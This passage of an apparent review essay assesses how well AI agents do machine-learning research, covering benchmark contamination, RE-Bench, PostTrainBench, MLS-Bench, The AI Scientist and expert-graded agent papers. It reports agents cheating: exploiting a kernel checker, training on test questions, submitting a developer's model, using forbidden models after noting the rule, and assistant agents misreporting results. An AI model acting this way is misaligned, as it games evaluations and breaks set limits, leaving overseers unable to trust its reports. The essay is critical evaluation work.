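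None of these comparisons gives the plain prompt extra model calls. The gains therefore show that something in SDA helps on other subjects, but not whether its specific method beats a simple vote over several plain-prompt answers.

The comparison across five models is less favourable. Schmidgall and Moor report an average improvement of 3.3%, but this is a relative gain. The average rose about 2.5 percentage points, from 72.0% to 74.5%. On MATH-500, where the agents had discovered the method, the five-model average rose by 1 point, and on GPQA it fell by 0.6.

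The average gain of 1 point across five models on MATH-500 is hard to reconcile with GPT-4o mini's original gain of 8. The five gains add up to 5 points, so if GPT-4o mini again gained 8, the other four models must have lost 3 points between them. Otherwise, GPT-4o mini gained much less in this comparison than in the first. Either way, the original result does not carry over well, even to the same test. This may be partly because stronger models had fewer mistakes left to fix, but that would explain a small gain, not a loss.

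Another mismatch suggests that GPT-4o mini's baseline did change. Its plain scores on MATH-500, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MedQA average 61.2% in the separately reported results but 64.5% in the five-model comparison. SDA's average rises less, from 67.4% to 68.3%, so its gain over the baseline shrinks from 6.2 points to 3.8.

Schmidgall and Moor do not explain the difference. It is too large to come from rounding, since the plain model's four scores would have to rise by about 13 points in total. The most likely explanation is that they reran the plain model with different prompts, settings or answer checking. Averaging the independent scores for MATH-500, GPQA and MMLU-Pro with Schmidgall and Moor's MedQA figure gives 65.3%, close to the 64.5% in the comparison. This suggests, but does not show, that the original baseline was too low.

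### What the archive and the linked laboratories added

The evidence that agents benefited from reading earlier agent papers is stronger than the evidence for any single method. The laboratories with and without access to those papers each wrote 40 papers, so both had the same chance to benefit from picking the best score. Those with access finished about 4 points higher. Both were measured against the same baseline, so a weak baseline cannot explain that gap.

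Other explanations are also possible. Laboratories with access reviewed ten papers before each project and the others only five, so more reading of any kind might have helped. Agents that build on earlier methods may also add another model call each time, so that accuracy and computation rise together. Schmidgall and Moor do not report the number of calls for each method, which would show whether this happened. The control group also had only two runs, so it is hard to know how much the results vary.

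Linking laboratories added less. The three linked laboratories averaged 78.7%, against 77.4% for the three further single runs, a difference of six or seven answers out of 500. Including the first single run raises the single-run average to 77.6%. The linked laboratories also read each other's papers, so they are closer to one experiment than to three independent ones. Their best method beat the best single-laboratory method by 1.6 points, or eight answers. By the same upper-bound calculation as before, at most about 0.8 points of that could come from having 120 tries instead of 40.

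Working in parallel saved time but probably did not reduce the number of papers needed. The linked laboratories reached 76.2% after about 21 papers in total, and the single laboratory after 23. At the average time per paper, this would have taken the linked laboratories about 10 hours and the single one about 29. The time saved is useful, but it is the ordinary benefit of running three laboratories at once and is not evidence that sharing made each paper more productive.

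### Gains that disappeared in other research

Research by people has the same problems. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested models that other teams had trained to reason better and found that many of the reported improvements were within the noise. The reported gains for Open-RS, a family of three models, were 10 to 15 points on several mathematics tests, but in the retest none of the three was significantly better than the model it was trained from.

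Some gains were real but depended on the baseline or the exam. Oat-Zero scored 79.4% on MATH-500, compared with 64.3% for the raw model it came from and 82.9% for the version that the raw model's developer had trained to follow instructions. On the 2024 edition of AIME, a hard American school competition, Oat-Zero improved on the raw model from 20.7% to 28.0%. On the 2025 edition, the two scored almost the same, at 8.8% and 8.7%. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this pattern as overfitting, where a method becomes good at a particular test without becoming much better at the subject.

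Shao and colleagues got a stranger result in 2025 when they trained models with spurious rewards. In reinforcement learning, a program rewards a model for correct answers, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. Shao and colleagues gave rewards at random instead. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewarding correct answers. The gains from random rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025, and models from the Llama and OLMo2 families improved little or got worse.

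One explanation for the gains is contamination, meaning that test problems were in the model's training data. When researchers showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them. A Llama model of similar size did so for 3.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) hypothesizes that training on meaningless rewards shifts the model towards retrieving memorized answers. Its scores would then rise without any improvement in reasoning.

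Other researchers dispute how much of the gains contamination explains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that the contamination was found only in test sets such as MATH-500, and that none of the data used for the reward training appears among Qwen2.5-Math's listed training sources. It gives more weight to how the training procedure limits each update and makes the model's choices less random. *Checking the Checkers* also describes evidence that stronger models outside the Qwen family can improve. The studies use different prompts and models, so the question is still open, but they agree that almost any reward can look useful when the test is older than the model.

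AgentRxiv did not train GPT-4o mini, so these findings do not apply directly, but the risk is similar. MATH was public for years before the model came out, and a prompting method might raise the score by helping the model recall a familiar solution. Schmidgall and Moor report no test for this. The gains on MMLU-Pro and MedQA make it less likely that memorised mathematics fully explains the improvement, but those tests also draw on older public questions.

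### A test that newer models have finished

MATH-500 no longer separates leading models. On Artificial Analysis's list, GPT-5 has the highest score, 99.4%, which means it missed three problems. Vals AI gives the same model 96.0% and has stopped running the test on new releases. This 3.4-point gap is larger than the gaps between most of the top models on either list.

MATH-500 already left little room for a useful discovery when the agents were working on it. The model that ran the laboratories, o3-mini, scores 91.8% in Vals AI's test, so it was designing methods to help a weaker model, GPT-4o mini, reach 78% on problems that o3-mini could mostly solve itself. Anyone who only wanted more correct answers could soon use a better small model instead of the agents' discovery. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano, which came out a month after AgentRxiv and costs less per token than GPT-4o mini, scores 80.2% with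 a single call.

Scores on much harder tests have risen in the same way. FrontierMath, from the research institute Epoch AI, consists mostly of private problems that experts have already solved. Its hardest part, Tier 4, has research-level problems. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, written when GPT-5 was current, estimated that all the available models together would solve less than 70% of the benchmark, even if run many times. GPT-5.4 Pro later solved 50% of Tiers 1–3 and 38% of Tier 4. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports. According to systems-analysis.ru, the revised Tier 4 has 43 problems, two of them public, so the score fits 40 correct answers on the 41 private problems.

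FrontierMath also shows how to check for leaked answers. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to many of its problems and solutions, while Epoch AI holds out the rest. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares the two groups. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems OpenAI can access and 42% of the held-out problems. On Tier 4, it solved 25% and 55%, respectively. The samples were small, and the opposite results give little reason to suspect a leak.

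Private problems can still have mistakes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that the June revision corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 12 in Tier 4, and removed another 12. Small differences between scores on any test should be treated with caution, since some may come from errors in the answer key.

With Tier 4 nearly complete, Epoch AI has turned to unsolved problems. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes 68 problems that were open in August 2026, each of which an AI must prove or disprove in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%) with a budget of $300 per problem. No model can have memorised a solution to an open problem, so this benchmark avoids one of the main doubts about MATH-500. But it is too difficult for comparing prompts on a small model, since every score would be zero.

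### The case for the agents

The experiment shows that a fairly weak model could repeatedly run a long search with only general direction from people. The best product of the search also helped on medical and general-knowledge questions that were not used to select it. The search was cheap enough for a laboratory to afford many failures.

Schmidgall and Moor can also fairly point out that many human papers report a higher benchmark score over a plain baseline, without a fresh test set or a comparison with voting at equal compute. If that counts as research for people, it should count for agents too. They acknowledge that raising MATH-500 accuracy is "not fully reflective of scientific discovery as a whole". Their results support a claim about search on a verifiable task, with human checking. The results do not show that the agents learned why one prompt works better than another, or that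 they found a method worth using over existing ones.

### A test that could settle it

A better experiment would separate the search from the final measurement. The agents would develop their methods on ordinary MATH problems and then submit one method, with its code and settings frozen. The researchers would test it once, on new problems of medium difficulty that neither the agents nor GPT-4o mini could have seen. AIME 2025 is new enough, but it has only 30 problems, and they are too hard, since GPT-4o mini solves about 15% of them.

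In a similar RSI-Bench task, an agent designs a reasoning workflow and can check it on 25 visible problems without access to the answer key. The final score comes from 12 hidden problems with different templates, so the agent cannot tune its workflow to them. With only 12 problems, however, a single answer changes the score by about 8 points.

A useful final test would need to be much larger. If two methods differ in correctness on 20% of problems, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about √(0.2 / n), where n is the number of problems. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point advantage at the usual 5% significance level, the standard error should be at most 3 / 2.8, or about 1.07 points, which requires around 1,750 problems. With only 500, the standard error would be 2 points, and the test would often fail to detect the advantage.

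The agents' method should be compared with a tuned plain prompt, a three-answer majority vote and a vote weighted by the model's confidence. Every method should get the same total number of tokens, since one long answer can use more tokens than two short ones. The same program should check every answer, and each method should run several times. To test whether the gains transfer to other models and subjects, the researchers could choose those models and subjects before seeing any results, then publish each score and not only the averages.

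Testing the agents themselves requires comparing whole searches. One group of laboratories would have access to earlier agent papers, and another would read the same number of papers from arXiv only. A third could be a simple program that varies known prompts and keeps the best on the development problems, with the same budget. Ten runs in each group, at the original $92 each, would cost under $3,000. A test of collaboration should compare three linked laboratories writing 40 papers each with one laboratory writing 120.

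If the simple program did as well as the agents, the agents' reading and reasoning would have added little beyond what repeated tries achieve. If the agents won the search but their method only tied with a majority vote, they would have rediscovered that asking a model more than once helps. A method that beat the vote on new problems, and again with other models, would be a small but real contribution to AI design.

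## Machine-learning tasks with an automatic score

AgentRxiv's agents could see the test questions, and no human researcher tried the same task. Other tests of research agents avoid one or both problems. They give the agent a computer, a time limit and a machine-learning goal, such as making a program faster or a model more accurate. A program then scores the result. The most informative tests also have human experts do the same task on the same hardware, because a score of 0.6 is hard to interpret without knowing what a skilled person would get.

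MLE-bench is a set of 75 Kaggle competitions that compares agents with humans using the competitions' own leaderboards. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents reached medal level in up to 47% of them in 2025. *EurekAgent* (Xin, Siow and colleagues, 2026) reports 85.71% on part of the benchmark, compared with 71.43% for the best earlier system. Those figures are six sevenths and five sevenths, so the subset may have had as few as seven competitions and the lead may be a single competition. Human entrants also used their own machines and often worked for weeks, so a medal is a loose standard for an agent that has a day.

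### Experts and agents against the same clock

METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, built a stricter comparison called *RE-Bench* in 2024 (Wijk, Lin and colleagues). It has seven research-engineering tasks, and 61 human experts made 71 eight-hour attempts at them. One task is to fine-tune GPT-2 to answer questions, and another is to build a scaffold that solves programming-contest problems in Rust.

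A third task is to speed up a kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU). The expert or agent starts with a working but slow version, a machine with powerful GPUs and a way to score new versions. They then repeatedly change how the kernel divides up its calculations or fetches data from memory, check that the output is still correct, and time it.

The seven tasks have different units, so Wijk and colleagues put them on a common scale. The starting solution scores 0 and a strong reference solution, prepared in advance, scores 1. If the starting solution has 20% accuracy and the reference has 60%, an attempt that reaches 50% scores (50 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 0.75. An attempt that beats the reference scores above 1. Experts scored above 0 in 82% of their attempts and matched or beat the reference in 24%.

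The comparison with agents depended on the time allowed:

| Total time per task | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts were narrowly ahead |
| 32 hours | The experts scored twice as high as the best agent |

For the experts, a 32-hour result is the best of four separate eight-hour attempts. Agents could split their time into many short attempts and keep the best. This suited them because they submitted new solutions more than ten times as fast as people did, and a few were excellent, though most scored close to zero. On the kernel task, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each found a solution that beat those of all nine experts who tried the task.

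Keeping the best of many attempts does much less harm with kernels than it did on MATH-500. A kernel that is much faster than the others will still be faster when someone times it again, so trying a hundred versions is a good way to work. But the checker has to be sound. Sakana AI's kernel-writing system, the AI CUDA Engineer, scored well by exploiting a flaw in its checker.

The models in that comparison are now two years old, and experts have probably lost their lead over longer periods on many tasks of this kind. Xin and colleagues' system wrote a kernel for another problem that runs in 2,005 microseconds, about 4% faster than the best published human version. Claude Opus 5.5 outperformed expert solutions on 86 of 100 scientific coding tasks, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026). Agents had up to 12 hours to improve a working program and were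 scored on hidden tests. This comparison used experts' solutions, whereas RE-Bench's experts worked under the same time limit as the agents.

Agents now also make use of long time budgets. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance, covers about 38,000 hours of agent work on 134 tasks. The average score across all tasks followed an S-shaped curve against the logarithm of time. In the middle of the curve, each equal gain required multiplying the time by the same factor, and later gains required a larger factor. The curve fits the average extremely closely, but the score on a single task can stay at zero for hours and then jump.

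### Training a model in ten hours

Post-training turns a raw language model, which has only learned to continue text, into one that follows instructions. In PostTrainBench, an agent gets a small raw model, one GPU, internet access and ten hours to make the model do well on a named benchmark. The agent has to find its own training data and write its own code. It may not train on the benchmark's questions or submit somebody else's model. A full test takes 28 runs, one for each combination of four models and seven benchmarks.

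In one run that Rank and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 4.5 had to train Google's Gemma-3-4B for HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. The raw model solved none of the first 20 problems. The agent looked for programming examples on the web, wrote a filter to remove any that came from the test, and began training on about 203,000 of them. The training timed out after almost six hours, 38% of the way through. With less than four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, tracked down a missing configuration file, and got a model that solved 29%. A final round with 30,000 examples raised this to 37%, and the use of Claude cost $4.62 in total.

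This is competent engineering, but the agent scored its drafts on 150 of HumanEval's 164 problems, so some test-set selection was possible. The effect on the score should be small because each run had only a few drafts.

In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%. The developers' own post-trained versions of the models averaged 51.1%, and the raw models averaged 7.5%. The 7.5% baseline exaggerates the agents' gains. One raw model scored 8.5% on GPQA, where random guessing would get 25%, because it often failed to answer in the required form. Showing the raw models a few solved examples, without any training, raised their average to 18.1%. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach the 30% range fairly easily by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers, but thought that scores near 50% would take harder techniques.

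Agents have since passed 30%. *TrainExplorer* (2026), a paper from November, gives these results (all in per cent):

| Who did the post-training | Overall | Function calling | School maths (GSM8K) | Competition maths (AIME 2025) | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The models' developers | 51.1 | 85.0 | 87.0 | 29.2 | 70.2 |
| TrainExplorer, running on GLM-5.2 | 39.0 | 92.0 | 78.5 | 11.4 | 34.7 |
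| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex | 36.2 | 94.4 | 69.5 | 7.5 | 26.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 32.9 | 47.1 | 68.9 | 10.8 | 36.1 |
| Nobody (raw models) | 7.5 | 1.5 | 20.4 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

In eight months, the best agents went from closing 36% of the gap between the raw models and the developers' versions to closing 72%. The overall score gives more weight to benchmarks on which the developers gained little, so a point on AIME counts about three times as much as a point on function calling (writing correct commands for other software). With those weights, AIME and creative writing account for about three fifths of the remaining gap between TrainExplorer and the developers.

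Part of the progress comes from scaffolds. GLM-5.2 scored 31.7% in Claude Code, so TrainExplorer's scaffold added 7.3 points to the same model. Earlier agents nearly always chose supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, and then spent their time adjusting the data and settings. TrainExplorer adds ordinary research practices that the model did not reliably follow by itself. It first lists candidate strategies from a library of over 300 papers, then changes one component per round so that each gain can be traced to a specific change. On the smallest of the four models, the score fell from 37.8% to 32.5% without the list and to 34.2% without the one-change rule.

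The agent's win over the developers at function calling is less impressive than it looks, because the developers' models also have to chat, write code and handle many languages, while the agent trains a separate model for each benchmark and can let its other abilities get worse. The result still shows that ten hours on one GPU can be enough to beat an expert team on a narrow target.

Some agents cheated. One loaded the full GPQA test, repeated it ten times in the training data, and wrote in a code comment that the purpose was to overfit. Another gave up on training and submitted the developer's finished model. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that the rules forbade using OpenAI's models to generate training data, but used them several hours later after repeated failures. A language model audited the runs, and any run it flagged received the raw model's score. Claude Opus 4.6 had the most flags, 12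 in 84 runs, and in one case it had renamed functions in copied test problems. Rank and colleagues see a link between capability and cheating, since Opus 4.6 was also the top-performing agent. Their evidence for this is weak, because the second-best agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had no flags.

PostTrainBench may soon lose some of its value as a measure of general ability, because developers can train agents on similar tasks. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a system that produces such training tasks in bulk.

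### Methods that have to work elsewhere

An agent can do well on PostTrainBench by choosing sensibly among known techniques. Machine-learning researchers also invent methods, and a method is only useful to others if it works outside the setting where it was developed. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can invent methods that meet this standard, using 140 tasks in 12 areas from language models to robotics.

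In each task, the agent may rewrite only one component, for example the optimizer (the rule that adjusts a model's parameters during training). Lyu and colleagues lock the training length and other shared settings, and their program rejects any model above a size limit. The agent receives the full code of at least three strong human methods, so it gains little from remembering a published one. Its own method must work in at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes.

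For each measurement, the worst human method gets 0 and the best gets 50 out of 100. The program combines the settings with a geometric mean, which lowers the score of a method with uneven results. If a method scores 80 in two settings and 5 in the third, its ordinary average is 55, above the best human method's 50, but its geometric mean is the cube root of 80 × 80 × 5, or about 32.

In the published results, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 36.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro 34.9 and GPT-5.4 27.8. The best human methods scored 42.6, which is below 50 because different methods win in different settings. But Opus 4.6 beat the human methods by 50.1 to 41.3 in optimization and theory, and by a smaller margin in robotics. These models are several releases old, and agents had only three test runs per task, so the scores are weak evidence of how the best current agents would do.

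Lyu and colleagues ran two automated search methods that received feedback from only two of a task's three settings. Scores on the two visible settings held steady or rose, while scores on the hidden one fell. This is the same danger as test-set selection, except that the selection is over whole datasets instead of individual questions. Telling the models to optimize performance rather than invent a method helped the weaker ones but made little difference to Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

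Experts who read the submissions found that agents mostly recombined parts of the human methods they had been shown and presented the result as new. Schmidgall and Moor had judged their own agents' prompting methods similarly. MLS-Bench makes it harder to pass off tuning as invention. Its score cannot distinguish a new idea from a good recombination that works in all three settings, though human researchers also publish many such recombinations.

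### Longer searches

A few experiments let agents run a long series of trials on one problem. In autoresearch, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent repeatedly edits the training code of a small language model, trains it briefly and measures its bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text (lower is better). The AI company Prime Intellect used agents to run a large search for the fastest way to train NanoGPT, a small model of about GPT-2's level, to a set quality. In the Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher, several agents worked in parallel on training a strong model with supervision from a weaker one. This problem stands in for the difficulty people would have supervising systems more capable than themselves.

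*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the NanoGPT and weak-to-strong agents both beat the human results they were compared with. For NanoGPT this was a quick change, since Rank and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark in which the best agents recovered only 46% of the speed-up that people had achieved, even with hints.

Lyu and colleagues class autoresearch as a single set-up with no test of whether a discovery generalises, and they note that methods that help small models often fail on larger ones. A faster training recipe for NanoGPT improves NanoGPT, but it would count as progress in AI design only if it also worked on a model that people want to use.

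### How much of AI research has a score

These experiments are good evidence that agents can do the engineering of machine-learning research and search persistently for a better score. In each case, though, people had already chosen the question and the measure. Kirgis and colleagues object that agents cannot "hill-climb their way into choosing a set of candidate hypotheses", or into recognising that an approach has failed. Wijk and colleagues similarly note that RE-Bench tasks are smaller than those in real research engineering, with clearer goals and faster feedback. Owen's early answer in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) is no, based on a test called InnovationEval.

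Much real AI research, though, is arguably optimization of this kind. Engineers at AI companies spend much of their time making kernels faster, cleaning training data and raising benchmark scores, and this work improves models. Xin and colleagues expect people to concentrate on choosing directions and measures and on checking validity, while agents do most of the exploring. Rank and colleagues think that automating only part of the work could speed up progress in narrow areas.

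The reply is persuasive where a trial takes little computation and its score can be trusted. It is weaker for the design of large models, where the decisive trial is a single expensive training run and researchers must predict its result from small runs. Lyu and colleagues tested this on five tasks about training language models. Agents could replace two of the three usual full-size runs with up to 20 smaller experiments within the same computing budget, choosing the size of each model and how much text to train it on. This gave them more freedom to work as a researcher would, but performance generally fell. Of the five models tested, only GPT-5.4 improved, and it used little of the budget.

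## Open-ended AI research held to human standards

No program can score open-ended research, so researchers have tested agents on it by sending machine-written papers to conference reviewers, by asking scientists to grade an agent's answer to a question they had studied in their own unpublished paper, and by comparing an agent's invention with one that people had already made. Agents have mostly done worse on these tests than on tasks that a program can score.

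### The AI Scientist's workshop paper

The Tokyo company Sakana AI and several university researchers built The AI Scientist, which takes a topic in machine learning and returns a finished paper. The 2024 version modified working code that people supplied, while the 2025 version writes its own. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) describes both.

The newer system proposes ideas and discards any that look too much like published papers. It then develops an experiment through a tree search, in which each new version of the code branches off from an earlier one. After each version runs, a model that can read images checks the plots for mistakes such as unclear labels. If the code crashes or a plot fails the check, the system marks that version as buggy and may repair it later. Otherwise it picks a promising version and tries to improve it.

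The search has four stages. The system gets a simple prototype working, tunes its settings, runs the main experiments, and removes parts of the method to see which ones matter. After each stage, a language model chooses the best version as the starting point for the next. After the last stage, the system writes the paper, searches for literature to cite, and passes the result to an automated reviewer.

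To see how human reviewers would judge the system's papers, Lu and colleagues submitted three of them to a workshop at ICLR 2025. Workshops are smaller meetings alongside the main conference, with lower standards for acceptance. This one focused on negative results in deep learning and accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. The organisers had agreed to the experiment, and the reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers came from an AI system, but not which ones.

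One of the three papers got scores of 6, 7 and 6, where 6 means "weak accept". This was above the average acceptance threshold, which the other two papers did not reach. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted the paper, but Lu and colleagues withdrew it, as they had decided in advance to do with every AI-generated paper.

With a 70% acceptance rate, three typical submissions have a 97% chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.3³), so one acceptance is a low bar. It doesn't show that the papers were worse than typical either, since three typical submissions would get at most one acceptance about 22% of the time. Lu and colleagues judged that one paper met the workshop's standard and that none met the main conference's, which seems fair.

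Lu and colleagues also helped by picking the most promising outputs at each stage and checking that the code ran and did what the paper described. They point out that without this filtering, the system would have produced the same papers along with others, at a greater total cost. But someone would still have had to find the good papers, which is a large part of a researcher's work.

### An automated reviewer that accepts too much

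Lu and colleagues also report that the papers get better with newer models and more computation. Their evidence is the score from the automated reviewer, which they describe as performing on a par with people. On ICLR papers from 2025, which the reviewing model could not have seen in training, its balanced accuracy was 66%. This is the average of its accuracy on papers that the conference accepted and its accuracy on papers that the conference rejected. Human reviewers also had 66%, in an experiment that compared two NeurIPS committees. The types of mistake, however, were very different:

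| Mistake | Human reviewers | Automated reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting a paper that deserved acceptance | 52% | 17% |
| Accepting a paper that deserved rejection | 17% | 52% |

(The table treats the conference's decision, or the other committee's, as the right one.)

The difference matters when most papers are weak. Suppose 10 of 100 machine-written papers deserve acceptance. At these rates, the automated reviewer would accept about 8 of the 10 good papers and 47 of the 90 bad ones, while human reviewers would accept about 5 good papers and 15 bad ones. This leniency may help explain why Agent Laboratory's automated reviewer, an adaptation of The AI Scientist's, rated papers so much higher than people did. It also weakens the evidence that newer models do better research, since these models may only have become better at writing papers that this reviewer rates highly.

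### What an acceptance is worth

Zochi, a system from the company Intology, got a paper into the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing. The paper presents a way to jailbreak language models, or get them to break their safety rules, by searching through many possible conversations. According to Kirgis and colleagues, people helped prepare the manuscript, review it internally and write the rebuttal, the reply to the conference's reviewers. A good rebuttal can rescue a borderline paper, so the acceptance was partly due to human work.

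Even an acceptance without human help would be weak evidence, because peer review is inconsistent. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. According to a summary by Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

These two figures are consistent if each committee accepts about 25 of every 100 papers. Both committees then accept the same 12 or 13 papers, and each accepts another 12 or 13 that the other rejects, so they disagree on about 25. Two committees choosing at random would agree to accept only about six papers, which suggests that reviewers do recognise quality, although a single decision is a noisy measure of it.

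The noise in peer review benefits anyone who submits often. If each of a system's papers has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of at least one acceptance, and can announce it without mentioning the rejections. Lu and colleagues avoided this problem by disclosing all three of their submissions and trying no other venue. Their success rate of one in three still excludes the drafts they filtered out before submitting.

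Reviewers can also miss borrowed ideas. In *All That Glitters Is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025), 13 experts compared 50 machine-written research documents with earlier work and judged that 24% paraphrased an existing method or borrowed heavily from one. These experts were looking specifically for copying, whereas an ordinary reviewer has a few hours, may not know the closest earlier paper, and usually assumes the authors have cited it.

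Developers can avoid hiding failures by reporting every run. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) gave an agent only a one- or two-sentence description of the research area, let it choose the question, and published all five consecutive runs. Without research advice from people, the agent produced a revised paper in each run, with results that another model could recompute. AI reviewers judged the papers to be at or near workshop level. But these reviewers read only the finished papers, and Luo and colleagues had found that a model given only the paper detects flawed research about as well as chance.

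Fujimura's 13 development runs also show how much people may determine an agent's research just by setting its area. With no area and no procedure for choosing a question, the agent settled on a classical probability problem and finished in 12 minutes, though it was allowed three hours. In one run restricted to computer science, 7 of its 15 ideas concerned compression, caching and similar topics, apparently because its instructions limited its storage and computing time. When Fujimura removed the restriction to computer science and suggested societal problems instead, 14 of 15 ideas addressed them. Other instructions also changed between runs, so the comparison is informal.

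### Six days on someone else's question

Kirgis and colleagues wanted graders who knew the subject better than a conference reviewer, so they ran shadow evaluations on two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. An author of each submission graded the agent's paper on the conference's scale.

One submission examined whether a language model's persona can be broken down into traits, such as cheerfulness or caution, and controlled by changing the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training). The other concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. If new data differ from the examples it was given, its accuracy can fall without warning. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls but not after harmless changes, such as a change of scale.

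Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. It had $3,000 to spend on the model, separate credit for GPUs, access to the web, and six days, including a one-day extension. The authors of the original papers helped to set these budgets and wrote the questions without hinting at a solution. They graded the results as follows:

| Criterion | Persona paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
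| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and people stepped in only to patch a scaffold bug, extend the deadline and ask for more readable drafts. No agent got stuck in a loop of errors it could not resolve, although 9 of 11 collaborators surveyed before the runs had expected this to happen. Assistant agents misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case.

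The graders also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but the problems came later. This matches two studies Fujimura cites, in which experts rated AI-generated research ideas as more novel than those of human experts, but the advantage disappeared once the ideas were carried out.

### Five ways the agents failed

Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and found five recurring failures, including poor judgement about what a publishable result requires. The TabPFN agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The persona agent similarly built its main results on five hand-picked traits, and the results did not hold up when it expanded the list to ten.

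The agents also responded to criticism without much creativity. Each could send drafts to a separate AI reviewer that saw only the finished document. In about fifteen rounds of revision, this reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders made later. When a paper needed a stronger experiment, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead. According to David Africa, who graded the persona paper, the agent's hypotheses became "narrower and less interesting" as it discarded one after another.

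Neither agent started over. The TabPFN agent ruled out six approaches within fourteen hours, then spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that the task could not be done. The set-up may have encouraged this, since it required a paper and did not let the agent abstain. But the agent had more than 100 hours left, and it could have given the question to an assistant agent that knew nothing of the failed attempts.

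Poor awareness of time and money made this worse. The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five, when its first method showed some positive results. It spent little more than a third of its model budget. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models learn how long work takes from human writing, and so have little sense of how much an agent can do in an hour.

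Finally, the agents drifted from their instructions. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, and NeurIPS would have rejected them without review for this. Kirgis and colleagues had also bought each agent one review from refine.ink, the best AI reviewing tool available to them, but only one agent used it.

### A second model, and graders with a stake

A poor scaffold can make a good model perform badly. To test whether this explained the first result, Kirgis and colleagues gave the TabPFN question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent had the opposite budget problem. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses, and had little left for testing its best candidate at scale or writing the paper. It found data with a real-world shift, an improvement on the mostly artificial shifts in the first experiment, but again produced a negative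 result without a new contribution.

This makes the scaffold a less likely explanation, but doesn't rule it out. The OpenClaw bug had forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and 5 in the persona run, and the agent lost some of its context each time, which could plausibly make it forget instructions. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news report, cites an expert who thinks the system had too few guardrails and that a stricter harness would fix some of the failures. Kirgis and colleagues had tried to improve the scaffold with Claude Fable 5, but it made sweeping changes based on a single example and didn't solve the main problems.

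The choice of graders is a more awkward problem. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had already answered the question in a different way. In a comment outside the formal review, Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". An outside reviewer could not have faulted it for that. The graders are also coauthors of the evaluation, and some members of its core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Kirgis and colleagues disclose all this and have published the reviews.

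Bias alone probably does not explain the low grades. The agents' AI reviewer had no competing paper, yet it also called the persona traits hand-picked and said that the TabPFN experiments did not support such a broad conclusion. This is only partial support, because the reviewer rejected every draft and may reject any paper. Another tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that this tool "cannot be trusted in isolation".

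The evaluation also lacks a human comparison. The original authors spent months on their papers and used far more GPU time, so a skilled researcher with only six days might also have got a low grade. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the Opus agents left resources unused and that the graders objected mainly to the choice of experiments, not their number. This is reasonable, but it would be much more convincing to have human researchers attempt the same questions in six days and not tell the graders which papers humans wrote. With only two questions, it is also hard to know how far the result generalises, especially to incremental research that needs less creativity.

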